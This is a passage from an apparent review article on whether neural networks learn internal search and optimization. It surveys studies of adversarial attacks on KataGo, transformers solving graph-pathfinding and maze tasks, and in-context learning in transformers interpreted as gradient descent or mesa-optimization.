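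All these programs plan, because their tree search is written in ordinary code. They lose because the search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. In the earlier minimax example, if the network scored the trapped queen at +8 instead of −8, the search would select the pawn capture. More search helps if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly.

Another attack found by Tseng and colleagues illustrates this. It induces KataGo to give away two stones when the rule against repeating a position prevents it from recapturing. This attacker won 91 percent of games at 512 visits per move but did worse than the ring attacks when KataGo searched more.

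The win rates are weak evidence about whether the network itself looks ahead, because misjudging the ring would mislead a network that follows a line of moves internally as well as one that relies only on heuristics. Researchers could test this by taking positions a few moves before the ring's capture and patching the network's activations at the point where the capturing stone will land. If the network looks ahead but misjudges the ring, that point should affect its current move, just as the rook's future square affected the knight sacrifice in chess.

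## Whether transformers learn to search graphs

Researchers can compare what a network has learned with a known correct algorithm when the task is to find a path through a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. Textbooks contain several short algorithms that solve this for any graph, whereas no practical method plays chess or Go perfectly. Researchers can also generate the graphs themselves, so they know what the training data contains and can remove statistical shortcuts from it. If the goal is more steps away than a transformer has layers, a single pass can't follow the path one step at a time, so the network has to work on several parts of the path at once or use another method.

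### Climbing back from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million weights on 16-node trees, in which every node except the root has exactly one parent. The input lists the edges in random order, followed by a goal, which is always a leaf (a node without children), and then the root. The network has to write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees.

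A smaller tree with seven nodes shows how it does this. The goal is F, and the network is at A.

```
    A
   / \
  B   C
  |   |
  D   G
  |
  E
  |
  F
```

The network works backwards from the goal, F, because each node on the way up has only one parent, while A leads to both B and C. Layer 1 copies each parent to its child's position in the edge list, and copies the goal to the last position. In each later layer, an attention head looks up the node most recently added to the last position and adds that node's parent there. Six layers can climb five edges this way.

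For longer paths, the network also starts the same climb from other nodes. It stores these extra path fragments at positions in the input that it no longer needs, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. A late layer can join two fragments that share a node. The table shows how this would work in the small tree if one register token started at D.

| After layer | Last position, climbing only | Register token | Last position, with merging |
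|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | D | F |
| 2 | F, E | D, B | F, E |
| 3 | F, E, D | D, B, A | F, E, D |
| 4 | F, E, D, B | D, B, A | F, E, D, B, A |
| 5 | F, E, D, B, A | D, B, A | F, E, D, B, A |

To test the climbing account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the same height above the goal. If the head in layer 3 encodes only which node is two edges above the goal, this swap should change nothing. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100 percent of its performance. Replacing the contents of the register tokens with those from other trees had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little at five, and a clear effect beyond that, where the network has too few layers to cover the path by climbing alone.

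The network also has a fallback for long paths. Its last two layers raise the scores of the current node's non-leaf children, since a leaf other than the goal is a dead end. This heuristic would not help in the small tree, because neither B nor C is a leaf.

The detailed analysis covers only edge lists ordered from the leaves to the root, though Brinkmann and colleagues saw similar mechanisms with other orders. Within those limits, this is strong evidence of look-ahead, because nodes that the network has not yet written determine which one it writes next. It is not evidence of search in the sense of comparing alternatives, because a tree has only one path up from the goal, so the network can ignore C.

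### Growing sets of reachable nodes

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used directed graphs without cycles, in which a node can have several parents. The network receives the edges, a start node and a goal node, and outputs the next node on a path between them. A graph's difficulty depends roughly on how far the network must explore before it can distinguish the right branch from a wrong one. In ordinary random graphs, this distance is usually one or two steps. They therefore also built a balanced training set, in which all distances were equally common and simple cues did not help.

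Researchers trained six-layer transformers on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes. The one trained on ordinary random graphs did badly when it had to explore five steps, although its training data included such cases. The one trained on a balanced set of graphs was almost perfect on every kind of test graph.

Saparov and colleagues propose that this network stores, for every node, the set of nodes reachable from it, and that each layer enlarges the sets by merging them. In the seven-node tree, the sets for A's two children would grow like this:

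| After layer | Reachable from B | Reachable from C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | G |
| 2 | D, E | G |
| 3 | D, E, F | G |

After layer 3 the goal is in B's set and not in C's, so the network should go to B. The distance each set covers can double with each layer. If a node's set contains everything within two steps, it can copy from the set of a node two steps away and then contain everything within four. Connecting two nodes 16 edges apart takes 5 layers by doubling and 17 by moving one edge per layer.

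The researchers looked for this algorithm by changing individual attention weights and tracing which ones the answer depended on. They found the expected chain of merges for almost all examples in the trained networks, but not in an untrained one. Many merges did not use the largest sets available, so the sets grew more slowly than they could have. This may be why a network trained on distances of up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

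If the network computes these sets for both children, it does something close to search, since it works out where each option leads and picks the one that leads to the goal. But the test only required merges along the correct path. It is evidence that the network computes which nodes are reachable, but it doesn't show how thoroughly the network explores the wrong branches.

Saparov and colleagues also trained eight-layer networks from 14 different random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks reached a mediocre level sooner, but the amount of training they needed to master the task showed no clear relation to their size. The researchers conclude that scale alone will not produce robust search. This extrapolates far beyond the small networks they tested, and they acknowledge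 that much larger ones, or training that moves from easy graphs to hard ones, might do better.

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) found that small transformers learned to plan three steps deep for most numbers of branches, but that their performance fell rapidly at greater depths. When they failed because of depth, they still learned a local heuristic but never learned the multi-step method. Bachmann and Nagarajan had earlier reported a more complete failure, in which transformers trained to predict the next token did not learn such planning at all.

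### When the training data reward a shortcut

For a simpler task, one can calculate when a network will fall back on a heuristic. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether transformers can identify which pairs of nodes in an undirected graph are connected by a path. The paper describes a graph by a matrix A, in which an entry is 1 if two nodes share an edge or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. An entry of Aᵏ is positive exactly when the two nodes are at most k steps apart.

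In their simplified transformer, an attention layer multiplies its input by itself three times. Leaving out constants, the first layer can therefore compute

(A · Aᵀ) · A = A³

because A is symmetric. The product in brackets finds nodes that share a neighbour and so are at most two steps apart, and the last factor adds those nodes' own neighbours, a third step. The next layer does the same with A³ and gets A⁹. A network with L layers can therefore handle distances of up to 3ᴸ. Ye and colleagues proved that this limit is exact if no weight is negative, and a standard transformer with two layers also reached 9 in their experiments.

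But a two-layer transformer trained on random graphs of 20 nodes did not learn this method. It was almost perfect on new random graphs and almost always wrong on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, where no path is longer than 9 edges. Adding layers did not fix this. The network relied on counting each node's edges. This works well in random graphs, where two nodes that each have many edges are usually connected. It fails on two separate cliques, groups in which every node is joined to every other, because all the nodes have many edges but no path connects the two groups.

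The training data caused this, because some of the random graphs contained connected nodes more than 9 steps apart. A two-layer network can't connect those nodes with the correct method, but counting edges often gives the right answer, so counting lowers the loss. When Ye and colleagues removed these graphs, the same kind of network learned a method that also worked on the chains. Keeping a small share of them did no harm. Overly easy graphs were a problem, because a one-layer network trained only on distances below its limit could not extend the method to slightly longer ones.

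### Choosing the nearest edge

A network can also find short paths without computing which nodes are reachable. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write the shortest path between two nodes in undirected graphs of up to 10 nodes. These transformers reached 99.42 percent accuracy on new graphs, while one-layer networks could not learn the task.

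The first layer gives every edge a position in an abstract space, so that edges close together in the graph tend to be close together there. These positions resemble ones that mathematicians can calculate from a matrix M with one row and one column per edge:

- M_ij = 1 if i and j are the same edge.
- M_ij = −1 / √(d_i d_j) if i and j are different edges that share a node, where d_i is the number of edges that share a node with edge i.
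- M_ij = 0 otherwise.

The coordinates come from the eigenvectors of M, which are lists of numbers that M only rescales. Those with the smallest rescaling factors above zero capture the overall shape of the graph. For the seven-node tree, treated as undirected, the first such list is:

| Edge | C–G | A–C | A–B | B–D | D–E | E–F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | 1.00 | 1.14 | 0.44 | −0.44 | −1.14 | −1.00 |

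A path from A to F can start with A–C or A–B. The edge at the goal, E–F, is at −1.00. A–C is 2.14 away from E–F and A–B is 1.44 away, so the rule gives A–B as the first step. Repeating the rule then gives B–D, D–E and E–F.

In the trained networks, some heads in the second layer attend to the edges at the current node and others to the edges at the goal, as this rule requires. In the network with four heads, the distances between edges correlated at 0.92 with the calculated distances. When Cohen and colleagues wrote the rule as a separate program, it found the shortest path in 99.32 percent of cases. One list of coordinates was enough for about 80 percent of graphs, and they added more lists for the rest, so a program with a fixed number of lists would probably do worse.

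Cohen and colleagues also predicted that a network would need at least as many numbers per token as the graph has edges, which is up to 45 with 10 nodes. Consistent with this, a network with 32 numbers per token failed and one with 64 succeeded. But other methods that store every edge might need as much room, and they report no experiment that moves an edge's representation inside the network and checks whether the path changes.

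If the account is right, the network compares the available edges without representing any route that follows from them. This only weakly meets the criterion of comparing alternatives, and it fails the criterion of predicting consequences. Yet the network produces paths as short as those from a real search, even in graphs it has never seen.

### Maps of mazes

In 2023, tilmanr and colleagues announced a project that produced transformers that solve small mazes from a list of connected squares. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues found in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) that linear probes could reconstruct the maze's walls from the activations at a single token, as early as the second layer. They also found an attention head that mostly attends to squares one step away along open connections.

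The network's routes did not always fit this map. On branching 6-by-6 mazes, its route ended at the target 99.2 percent of the time, but only 84 percent of routes avoided walls. A smaller network, trained only on mazes without forks, reached the target in 94.5 percent of these mazes and produced a valid route in 37.5 percent. The larger network chose the right square 98 percent of the time at a random point on the route, but only 86.7 percent of the time at the first move. The first move depends most on what lies ahead, so a network that followed the path square by square without planning should do worst there.

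The evidence from Ivanitskiy and colleagues was mostly correlational. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) intervened on the networks' activations in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They broke the activations down into features, much as Lin and colleagues did for the chess network BT4, and found features for individual connections between squares. Switching one of these features on or off could make the network write a route that fitted the altered maze, though switching connections on worked better than switching them off. In one of their two networks, each connection involved a general feature as well as a specific one, which may explain why earlier edits based on linear probes had failed.

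These features describe the maze as it is, and a network would need them whether it plans or follows heuristics. tilmanr and colleagues had also proposed probing for the squares on the future route, which would test for a plan more directly.

### Writing the search down

All of these networks must choose their next node in a single pass. If a network can instead write down the nodes it tries, the text serves as its memory, and each pass only has to make one move of the search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) analysed this case for depth-first search. The algorithm moves to an unvisited child, continues from there, and goes back to the parent when no unvisited child is left. In the seven-node tree it might write A, C, G, C, A, B, D, E, F, with four wasted moves before it turns to B.

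Ma and Sojoudi construct a two-layer transformer that makes every move correctly. The first layer copies information from each token to the next. In the second layer, one head gives a high score to the current node's unvisited children, and another gives a lower score to the node it was reached from. The network therefore goes back only when the current node has no unvisited children. The transformer's size, measured as the number of heads times the numbers per token times the bits per number, grows in proportion to N log N for a graph with N nodes. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a single-layer transformer would need a size at least on the order of N² when the graph has many edges.

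Trees are easier to search than general graphs. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses one-layer transformers that write the path from the goal up to the root and then reverse it, so they never have to backtrack from a wrong branch.

More layers let Ma and Sojoudi's construction look ahead before each written move. With k layers, for k of at least 3, it can detect whether a child leads to the goal within a total of

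1 + 2^(k−3)

steps from the current node. This is 3 steps for four layers, 5 for five and 129 for ten. In the small tree, F is four steps from A, so five layers would be enough to go to B at once. The test only shows whether the goal is within range, so the network may still take a longer route than necessary.

This look-ahead result proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Ma and Sojoudi do prove that gradient descent with a vanishingly small step size can learn plain depth-first search. Their proof fixes the first layer by hand, starts the second from specially chosen weights and uses training examples designed for the purpose. In an experiment with 16 nodes, the trained network eventually made correct moves on all 64,325 test states from random graphs.

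Saparov and colleagues trained every layer and got a less encouraging result. Three-layer networks learned to continue a depth-first search at every graph size tested, but larger graphs took more training. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more total computation. Writing out the steps removes the need for many layers, but it does not make the search easy to learn. A language model that solves a problem this way is also searching in its text, so its success is not evidence that it can search within a single forward pass.

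### Depth, data and the type of graph

A network's depth limits how many edges it can follow in one pass, but a few layers are often enough. In a graph of 10 nodes, no shortest path has more than 9 edges, and two layers are enough to detect a connection between nodes 9 edges apart. Cohen and colleagues' networks nevertheless learned a geometric method. The comparison is imperfect, because finding the shortest path is harder than detecting a connection, and their networks could pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones. Still, lack of depth doesn't obviously explain why the networks learned that method.

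Within the limit, the training data matter more. When trained on random graphs, Saparov and colleagues' network learned to look only a short way ahead, and Ye and colleagues' network learned to count edges. Training on a different selection of graphs led each network to learn a method that worked on more graphs. On large graphs, though, networks often failed to learn to search even with well-chosen data.

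The effect of graph type is harder to isolate. Working backward from the goal suits a tree because each node has only one parent. In an undirected graph, the same method would branch at almost every node, so information about distance is more useful to a network. But Brinkmann and colleagues used six layers on trees, while Cohen and colleagues used two on undirected graphs, so either depth or graph type could explain why the networks' methods differ. Training networks of both depths on both kinds of graph, then applying the same interventions to all four, would separate the two explanations.

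## In-context learning as gradient descent inside the forward pass

A language model often gets better at a new task after reading a few examples of it, even though its weights stay fixed. One explanation of this in-context learning is that the network fits a small model to the examples as it processes them, using gradient descent, the same method that trained the network. If so, the forward pass contains an optimization process that nobody programmed, and the network is a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The best evidence comes from small transformers trained on linear regression, where researchers can check every step by hand.

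*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) describes a common version of the task. Each prompt has its own hidden list of coefficients w, drawn at random. The prompt contains several inputs x_i with their answers y_i = w · x_i, then one more input whose answer the network has to predict. Because every prompt has new coefficients, the network has to infer them, or something equivalent, from the examples. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes this kind of training as learning a learning algorithm from data.

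### One attention layer as one gradient step

Suppose each input is a single number, so the small model predicts w · x with a single coefficient w. Its loss on the examples is half the sum of the squared errors:

L(w) = ½ Σ (w x_i − y_i)²

The slope of this loss is Σ (w x_i − y_i) x_i. A gradient step with learning rate η moves w against the slope, by

Δw = η Σ (y_i − w x_i) x_i

For example, gradient descent can fit y = wx to the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), for which the correct weight is w = 2, starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of η = 0.1. The errors are 2 and 4, and the sum of each error times its input is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, so the first step moves w to 1.0. The errors are then 1 and 2, the sum is 5, and the second step moves w to 1.5. For the input 3, the prediction goes from 0 to 3.0 to 4.5, and the true value is 6. Each step multiplies the error in w by 1 − η Σ x_i², which is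 0.5 here.

At a new input x, one step changes the prediction by Δw · x, or

change = η Σ (y_i − w x_i) · (x_i x)

Attention has the same form, since it weights each value by the product of the query and that value's key. Ordinary attention first converts these products into proportions with the softmax function, whereas linear attention uses them directly. If the query is x, the keys are the x_i and the values are the errors y_i − w x_i, then linear attention scaled by η gives exactly the change in the prediction. In the example, this is 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3.0.

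*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives weights for a linear attention layer that performs one step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. Each example is one token that holds both x_i and y_i, and the last token holds the new input and a 0. The layer updates all the tokens at once, subtracting from each token's second number the amount by which the gradient step would raise the prediction for that token's input. An identical layer can then take the next step.

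| | First example | Second example | New input | Implied w | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −3) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| After layer 2 | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The network reads its prediction from the last token and reverses the sign. The errors left in the example tokens imply the value of w, which the network doesn't store anywhere. The original construction averages the loss over the examples instead of summing it, which only rescales the learning rate.

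Gradient descent is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it does not meet the stricter definition of search that Taufeeque and colleagues applied to Sokoban, because it improves a single value of w without comparing several. The layer also computes only the slope of the loss, not the loss itself. Whether squared error is a goal of the network is a separate question.

### Trained layers compared with the construction

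The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on prompts of ten examples, each with ten input numbers. They compared it with one step of gradient descent at the best learning rate.

On 10,000 new tasks, the two made nearly the same predictions. Their sensitivities (how much the prediction changes when an input changes slightly) also agreed almost perfectly. Because the layer's prediction is linear in the new input, its sensitivities are the coefficients it has inferred. In the example above, after one step, raising the input from 3 to 4 raises the prediction from 3.0 to 4.0, so w is 1.0.

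Two different algorithms could still produce the same coefficients, so the researchers also compared the weights. Doubling the product of the key and query matrices and halving the product of the value and output matrices leaves the layer's output unchanged. After the researchers corrected for this rescaling, the trained weights looked like the constructed ones. A layer that used the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as each original. Averaging the weights of two networks that work differently would usually produce a bad network.

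The layer also fails where gradient descent fails. A learning rate tuned for small inputs is too high for large ones. The examples (3, 6) and (4, 8) also fit w = 2, but a step with a rate of 0.1 takes w from 0 to 5, and the prediction for the input 3 becomes 15. When von Oswald and colleagues made the inputs larger than in training, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way. Larger inputs would not have made an exact solver worse. They also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once. The layer and gradient descent both quickly diverged, but with each update scaled by 0.75, both lowered the loss equally well.

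The evidence for this one layer is stronger than for any mechanism described so far in chess or Sokoban, because it covers the outputs, the weights and the failures. The task and the network are also far simpler.

### Several layers and better steps

With several layers, trained networks do better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Suppose the squares of the examples' inputs add up to 4 in one direction and 1 in another. A learning rate low enough for the first direction makes slow progress in the second. GD++, a variant of gradient descent named by von Oswald and colleagues, reduces this imbalance by also shrinking the inputs in every layer. It multiplies them in each direction by 1 minus γ times that direction's sum. With γ = 0.1, the factors are 0.6 and 0.9, and the sums become 1.44 and 0.81, so a single learning rate suits both directions much better.

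A looped network, which applied the same layer twice, made predictions that matched those of GD++, and the researchers could again average its weights with the constructed ones without hurting performance. A network with five different layers also matched GD++, but only after the researchers tuned a separate learning rate and γ for each layer. Averaging the weights then raised the loss, at least with the simple scaling correction they used. The evidence for the deeper network is therefore mostly behavioural, and GD++ is easier to fit to that behaviour when it has ten adjustable numbers.

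Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved which weights are best for one linear attention layer. The best layer takes a single gradient step, but with a different step size in each direction, which mathematicians call preconditioning. If the inputs follow a normal distribution with variance λ_i in direction i, and each prompt has n examples, the step size for the average loss is

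step_i = 1 / [ (n + 1)/n · λ_i + (1/n) Σ λ_k ]

For two directions with variances of 4 and 1, this gives:

| Examples in the prompt | Step where the variance is 4 | Step where the variance is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Very many | 0.25 | 1.00 |

With many examples, the step size approaches 1 divided by the variance, so a single step comes close to the exact solution. With few examples, the best layer takes smaller steps, because the examples may not be representative. Training sets these step sizes once for all prompts.

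As Ahn and colleagues note, *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves that training a single layer with gradient descent reaches this optimum. Much less is certain for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues proved only that, among weights that make each layer take a preconditioned step, there are points where the gradient of the training loss is zero or arbitrarily close to it. Training could settle at such a point or elsewhere, and they show that the loss can have more than one such point. In their experiments with three layers, five input numbers and 20 examples, training approached the predicted weights, and the loss fell almost to zero. These experiments fixed much of each layer's structure in advance.

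### Which algorithm a larger transformer learns

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with softmax attention and feedforward layers, then compared the models' predictions with those of several textbook methods. Their main network had 16 layers and received up to 40 examples, each with eight input numbers.

Its predictions were closest to those of ordinary least squares, which finds the coefficients with the lowest possible squared error. With a single input number, the solution is

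w = Σ x_i y_i / Σ x_i²

In the earlier example this is 10 / 5 = 2, which gives the correct prediction of 6. One step of gradient descent and averaging the nearest examples both matched the network's predictions much less closely. With fewer than eight examples, many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and the network's predictions matched those from the smallest set, which is the conventional least-squares solution.

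When the researchers added noise to the answers, the network behaved like ridge regression, which adds a constant to the denominator, pulling the coefficients towards zero. If the constant is 1, w falls to 10 / 6, or about 1.67, and the prediction for the input 3 falls to 5.0. The best constant is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the hidden coefficients. At every noise level tested, the network's behaviour most closely matched ridge regression with this constant.

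The best description also depended on the network's depth.

| Layers | Closest textbook method |
|---|---|
| 1 | One step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Ordinary least squares |

These tests compare only outputs, and several algorithms produce the same output. Gradient descent that starts at zero and takes enough steps also ends at the smallest coefficients that fit. The deep networks could therefore be taking many gradient steps or solving the equations another way.

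Akyürek and colleagues trained probes to predict two quantities from the network's activations: the sum of the products x_i y_i, which is 10 in the example, and the least-squares solution, which is 2. The probes could recover the sum from about layer 7 but the solution only from about layer 12, as expected if the network computes the solution from the sum. They did much worse on a network trained with the same coefficients in every prompt, which did not have to infer them. But both gradient descent and the direct formula use the sum, so finding it does not show which method the network uses. The probes also had to be nonlinear to work well, whereas the constructions store these quantities in a form that a linear probe could recover.

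### From regression to next-token prediction

All these networks were trained explicitly to solve regression problems from examples. Language models learn to predict the next token, and nobody divides their input into examples and answers. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, therefore trained transformers to continue sequences in which each token is a list of numbers:

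s_next = W s + noise

W is a random matrix that stays the same within a sequence but differs between sequences. In two dimensions, for example, the token might rotate around the origin by the same unknown angle at every step. A network can estimate W by regression if it treats each token as an input and the next token as the target.

When tokens already contained both the current and the previous state, a single linear attention layer again learned a gradient step almost exactly. The weights of a trained six-layer network also had such a simple structure that the researchers could describe each attention head with 16 numbers instead of 3,200 and lose almost no accuracy.

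They propose that deeper networks work partly by transforming the new input instead of correcting w step by step. In the running example, the exact prediction is 10 × (3 / 5). A network can approach 3 / 5 = 0.6 by starting with z = 0 and repeating

z_next = z + 0.1 × (3 − 5z)

This gives 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525. Multiplying by 10 gives 3.0, 4.5 and 5.25, exactly the predictions of gradient descent after one, two and three steps. The two methods have the same outputs after every step and differ only in the quantities inside the network. Faster versions of this method vary the step size and add momentum, so they need fewer layers.

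Probes found signs of both methods. Separate linear probes could read the next token and the transformed input more accurately in deeper layers and with longer sequences. Von Oswald and colleagues conclude that the network uses both methods at once, but the probes alone can't show that it uses the transformed input to make its prediction.

The researchers then trained standard transformers with softmax attention, giving them one state per token. The first layer learned to copy the previous token into the current one, which creates the pairs needed for regression. When each token revealed only part of the state, the first layer stored several earlier tokens, as the theory predicts. For example, if the state has 15 numbers and each token shows 5, the network needs at least three tokens to reconstruct it.

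The later layers hardly depended on softmax, the operation that seems to rule out the linear construction. When the team replaced any one softmax layer after the first with a linear layer trained to imitate it, the loss barely changed, provided that tokens contained enough numbers. Three- and seven-layer networks also predicted about as well as three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm. The researchers had tuned that algorithm to predict well, not to resemble the transformers, so this match is better evidence than the match for the five-layer network.

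The main alternative is that the network looks up similar inputs. Softmax attention can do this by averaging the stored answers, giving more weight to examples whose inputs have a larger product with the new one. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input 3, the products are 3 and 6, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, so the prediction is 3.9. No weighted average of 2 and 4 can reach 6, the value given by y = 2x. On the sequence task, this method got worse as tokens grew longer, but least squares did not.

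The proposed mechanism also explains a mistake the networks made. Given regression examples as a plain sequence, they improved with more examples, although they had not been trained on such tasks. But a first layer that pairs every token with the next also pairs each answer with the following input. It would turn 1, 2, 2, 4, 3 into the pairs (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 3), of which (2, 2) and (4, 3) are meaningless. Least squares on all four gives w = 26 / 25 = 1.04 and a prediction of about 3.1 instead of 6. The transformers' error curve was similar to that of a least-squares program with the same faulty pairing. Placing a specially trained separator token after each answer made the networks considerably more accurate.

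These results are good evidence that transformers trained on these sequences learn to fit a linear model to their input. The evidence that they do so by gradient descent is strongest for a single linear layer. All the sequences came from artificial systems, so separate evidence is needed to establish whether language models trained on text do the same.

### Building the optimizer into the layer

If attention layers approximate least squares, a layer that solves it exactly should do better. Von Oswald and colleagues designed such a layer and called it the mesa-layer. It keeps two running totals, which in the one-number case are

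G = Σ x_i y_i and H = Σ x_i²

and outputs G / (H + λ) times the new input. Here λ is a small constant that works as in ridge regression. With λ = 0, the running example gives 10 / 5 × 3 = 6 in a single layer. A network with one softmax layer for copying and one mesa-layer predicted the artificial sequences better than all the standard transformers tested, and deeper transformers came closer to its performance.

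The original mesa-layer had to process tokens one at a time, which made it too slow to train on large amounts of text. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) solved this by using the conjugate gradient method, which approaches the solution in a few steps and allows parallel training. The layer can stop as soon as the solution is accurate enough, so it uses more computation on some inputs than on others. With zero steps, it reduces to a form of linear attention. The new layer can also gradually give less weight to older examples.

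They trained versions with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion weights on ordinary text. At each size, MesaNet predicted held-out text better than several recent recurrent networks and a transformer with the same overall design. It was worse than the transformer at recalling specific details from earlier in the text, and it needs more computation than the other recurrent networks.

MesaNet's designers built in an optimizer for in-context learning, much as the value iteration network had a built-in planner for navigation. Training determines only which inputs and answers the optimizer receives. MesaNet's success shows that solving regression problems inside a network helps with text, but it is only indirect evidence that ordinary transformers learn to solve such problems internally, because an exact solver could help even if they use another method.

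### When training reaches the gradient step

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024), Zheng, Huang and colleagues proved under what conditions a single linear attention layer trained on next-token prediction learns the gradient step. In their sequences, each number in a token is the corresponding number in the previous token multiplied by a hidden factor. The factors are complex numbers of magnitude 1, so each number's magnitude stays the same throughout the sequence.

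If the numbers in the first token are drawn independently from the same zero-mean distribution, such as a normal distribution, training converges to a layer that performs exactly one gradient step on the least-squares problem. The proof assumes training with vanishingly small steps from specially structured starting weights. In simulations that started from random weights, the layer learned a similar solution whose learning rates differed between positions in the token.

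Learning the gradient step does not guarantee good predictions, however. In a long sequence, the layer's prediction for each number is the true value multiplied by c x², where x is that number's value in the first token and c is the learned rate. The prediction is correct only if c x² = 1, but c has to be the same for every sequence. For long training sequences, the loss is lowest when

c = (average of x⁴) / (average of x⁶)

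For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this is 3σ⁴ / 15σ⁶, or 1 / (5σ²). The prediction for a number that starts at σ is then only 0.2 times the true value, rising to 0.8 times at 2σ and 1.8 times at 3σ. On average, the prediction is one fifth of the true value, however long the sequence.

The regression task avoids this problem because its examples are independent, so the average squared input in a long prompt is always close to σ² and one learning rate suits every prompt. In Zheng and colleagues' sequences, the average depends on the first token. A single step works only for unusual distributions of that token, such as one where it always has a single nonzero entry of the same size. Zheng and colleagues suggest using deeper or more complex networks, since several gradient steps can correct the errors left by one.

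Training does not always lead to the plain gradient step. Zheng and colleagues prove that when every sequence starts with a token of all ones, the layer learns something else unless some of its weights stay fixed during training. In their simulations, it learned what looks like a preconditioned step, similar to the one Ahn and colleagues derived for regression.

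## Whether language models learn in context by gradient descent

The evidence for gradient descent inside the forward pass comes from small transformers trained on artificial data. Researchers disagree about whether it applies to language models trained on ordinary text. *Context Collapse* (2026) still lists gradient descent among the explanations of in-context learning in language models, but the supporting studies it describes are about regression.

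### Attention written as a weight change

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that in-context learning in ordinary language models is an implicit form of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a task.

They start from the same likeness between a gradient step and linear attention as the regression construction, but read it in reverse, treating attention to the examples as a change in weights. Without the softmax, the examples in a prompt contribute this to an attention layer's output:

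Σ v_i (k_i · q) = (Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q

Here v_i and k_i are the values and keys of the example tokens, and q is the query of the last token. The expression in brackets is a matrix, so attending to the examples has the same effect as adding that matrix to the layer's weights. If the keys are 1 and 2, the values 3 and 1, and the query 2, attention gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10. The equivalent weight change is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, which also gives 10 when multiplied by the query.

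The algebra is correct, but the 5 is a gradient step only if the values 3 and 1 are errors in predicting something. In the regression construction, the values are prediction errors because von Oswald and colleagues chose the weights to make them so. In a language model, they could encode anything, such as which word the token is. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that softmax attention may work in a more complicated way.

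### Comparing prompts with fine-tuning

They therefore compared in-context learning with actual fine-tuning in two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For in-context learning, they put up to 32 examples in the model's prompt. For fine-tuning, they trained the model on the same examples in the same order, taking one gradient step per example and updating only the key and value matrices.

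In the smaller model, in-context learning corrected 85.6 percent of the mistakes that fine-tuning corrected. This overlap is limited evidence that the two methods work the same way, because in-context learning can correct most of a model's mistakes whatever its mechanism. On one sentiment task, it raised accuracy from 70.5 percent to 92.7 percent, so it must have corrected at least three quarters of the model's earlier mistakes. It was also considerably more effective than fine-tuning. Across the six tasks, accuracy averaged 55 percent with neither method, 64 percent after fine-tuning and 76 percent with examples in the prompt.

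Dai and colleagues also measured how the examples changed each attention layer's output and compared this with the change from fine-tuning. The average similarity was 0.186 in the smaller model, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For random changes, it was 0.002. The two methods' attention weights on the examples had a rank correlation of 0.193, compared with 0 for random weights.

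As further support, they added a running average of past values to attention, modelled on momentum in gradient descent. This raised a small model's average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9 to 54.7 percent. But the change also makes attention favour recent tokens, and they note that this was already known to help language models.

### Untrained networks get similar scores

In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) point out that "gradient descent" means different things in the two lines of research. In the regression studies, the network fits a small model such as y = wx, whose gradient is simple. Dai and colleagues claim that the language model in effect fine-tunes itself, and a language model's gradient is much more complicated.

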